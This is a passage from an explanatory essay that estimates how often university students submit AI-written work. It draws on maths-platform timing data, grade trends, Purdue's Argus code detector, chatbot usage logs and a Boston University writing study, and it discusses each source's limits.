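News outlets and lecturers are more likely to write about a class with a startling result. Suppose 1,000 lecturers each set a perfect trap for 100 students, and each student has a 12% chance of having submitted largely AI-written work. By chance alone, the lecturer with the most cases would probably find 23 or 24, about twice the expected 12. Real classes also differ in their subjects, rules and students, so their results would vary even more. A class with only three cases would go unreported. Teague's and Serrano's figures may be accurate for their own classes, but averaging them would not give an estimate for universities.

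Researchers can avoid this problem by studying every student on a platform or at a university. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a study by Sina Rismanchian of the University of California, Irvine, and researchers at the publisher McGraw Hill. They analysed millions of interactions with ALEKS, an online maths platform, and compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are much harder to give to one. By late 2025, college students were spending 27% less time on word problems than before ChatGPT, but about as long as before on graphing problems. In supervised placement tests, the time spent on word problems returned to normal, while the share answered correctly fell from about 80% to 60%. Performance on graphing problems did not fall, so a general decline in maths skills is unlikely to explain the results.

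The 27% can be turned into a rough estimate of how many problems students outsourced:

share of problems outsourced = fall in average time ÷ share of time saved on each outsourced problem

Students outsourced 27% of problems if a chatbot saves all the time a problem would take, or 36% if it saves three quarters of that time. Both estimates assume that students who worked without AI took as long as before. They are also shares of maths problems, many of them low-stakes practice, so they can't be compared directly with shares of essays.

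University grades cover more kinds of work. Igor Chirikov, who also led the *Science* study, examined the marks of more than 500,000 students at a Texas university from 2018 to 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees*. In courses whose assignments AI could easily do, the share of A grades rose 13 percentage points from its 2022 level. He did not find the same increase for in-person exams.

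This pattern suggests that AI improved many students' homework, but the 13 points are not an estimate of how many students submitted largely AI-written work. The share of A grades stays the same when a student who would have got an A anyway submits a generated essay, or when a generated essay raises a mark from a C to a B. The share can also rise because a student who only had AI correct the grammar moved from a B to an A.

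### Six years of one programming course

A programming course at Purdue University in Indiana provides more detailed evidence, because its server saves a copy of students' code each time they test it. Racovan, May and colleagues (*Argus*, 2026) built software that searches these copies for signs of AI. The researchers can see whether a student wrote the program gradually or pasted it in.

Argus gives each student a score based on several signals. It looks for features of the C programming language that the course doesn't teach and the assignment doesn't need, and for style habits common in AI-generated code. A comment that names a chatbot also adds to the score, since students sometimes copy more than they meant to. Argus then checks whether a student finished unusually fast for the length of the assignment, and whether at least 30 new lines appeared at a rate of 15 or more per minute.

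Racovan and colleagues ran it on work from six spring semesters with the same lecturer and similar assignments. They also compared each student's average score with their marks on supervised written exams. A correlation of −1 would mean that exam marks always fell as scores rose, and 0 would mean that they showed no overall tendency to rise or fall.

| Spring semester | Average Argus score | Correlation with exam marks |
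|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| 2022 | 0.5 | Near zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | Near zero |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.24 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.45 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.54 |

Argus flagged little of the code from 2020 and 2022, which serves as a baseline, like the old admissions essays that Isley and colleagues tested.

The scores alone don't measure how many students used AI. In 2026, three staff members reviewed the 300 students with the highest scores, along with anyone who ranked in the top 150 on a single assignment. They judged each student independently, then met to agree on a verdict. They flagged 267 of the 584 students who had taken the first midterm exam, or 45.7%.

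Staff reviewed only the 2026 students, so the baseline doesn't show how often they would wrongly flag someone. They also knew the work came from a year when AI was widely used, and they spent a median of about 90 seconds on each student. Racovan and colleagues could test for wrongful flags by mixing code from 2020 with the 2026 code without telling the reviewers which was which.

The reviewers gave students what the researchers call "extreme benefit of the doubt". Among the 150 students with the highest scores, they cleared four, some of whom had only pasted in text from the assignment sheet or seemed to have programmed before. The reviewers may also have missed students who typed out a chatbot's code slowly or asked it to use only what the course had taught. Argus gives less weight to any feature that many students in the class use, so it could become less sensitive as AI use spreads.

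The exam results make it more likely that the scores measure AI use. If high scores mostly came from experienced programmers who used advanced features, those students should have done well in exams. The correlation between scores and exam results was slightly positive in 2020, which fits that explanation, but strongly negative by 2026. Flagged students averaged 61.9% on their exams, compared with 73.5% for the others. The correlation doesn't show whether relying on AI kept students from learning or whether struggling students were more likely to use it. Either would suggest that high scorers had help with their homework, but neither would show that 45.7% is the right share.

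The rise since 2023 is less certain than the difference between 2020 and 2026. Racovan and colleagues weighted each signal based on code from leading models, so Argus may be worse at recognising code that older chatbots wrote in 2023 and 2024. Some of the jump in 2026 may therefore be due to Argus being better at detecting code from the chatbots students were using by then.

The 45.7% includes every student the reviewers flagged on at least one of 13 assignments, so even if every flag is correct, it doesn't measure how many students had mostly AI-generated coursework. A flag can also mean that AI wrote only part of a program. Students with one flagged assignment averaged 69.4% on the exams, not far below the unflagged students, while those with eight or more averaged 54.4%. The 45.7% is well above the 28% of Delphino's respondents who admitted using AI for code when it was forbidden, but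 those respondents were students in an online master's programme in an earlier year.

### What students ask chatbots

*Anthropic on how university students are using generative AI* (April 2025) analysed 574,740 conversations that people with university email addresses had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, over 18 days. It classed about 47% as "direct", meaning the student wanted an answer or a piece of text with little back-and-forth. Examples included requests for answers to multiple-choice questions and for help rewriting business texts to get past plagiarism detectors.

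The 47% counts all direct conversations, including those in which a student asks what a word means, so it is not a cheating rate. Anthropic divided direct conversations into those about solving problems and those about producing content such as essays. Each type made up between 23% and 29% of all conversations. The content type is closer to AI-written work, but it also includes study guides.

These are shares of conversations, not of students, so someone who has 30 conversations about one essay counts 30 times. The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds* notes that 38.6% of the users studied computer science, compared with 5.4% of US students, and that some users may have been university staff. Students who used ChatGPT instead aren't included.

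OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) uses a larger set of logs but has the same limitation. It reports more than 460 million US messages a week about classwork and homework at the busiest time of the school year. The total includes school pupils, and OpenAI acknowledges that its analysis doesn't show how many users were practising and how many just wanted quick answers.

A chatbot log ends when the student leaves the chatbot, so it doesn't show what they handed in. Researchers need both the conversation and the finished work. Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI use in college writing classes*, collected both from students in writing courses at Boston University. The students had free access to the paid version of ChatGPT and had to mark in blue any text they copied from it.

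*Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint* (Petrova, 2026) reports that 18.6% of the 290 requests in 34 students' logs asked ChatGPT to write new text. Across the essays of all 50 participants, only 8.2% of the words were copied from ChatGPT, and more than half of the students had copied nothing. Students who asked for text evidently didn't always use it, or used only a few phrases.

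The 50 students volunteered after the course ended, so heavy AI users may have stayed away, and some participants may have forgotten to mark copied text. The courses also allowed students to generate up to half of an essay with AI. A student who followed that rule could not have handed in largely AI-written work, so the low share of blue text is weak evidence about courses where students hide what they copy.
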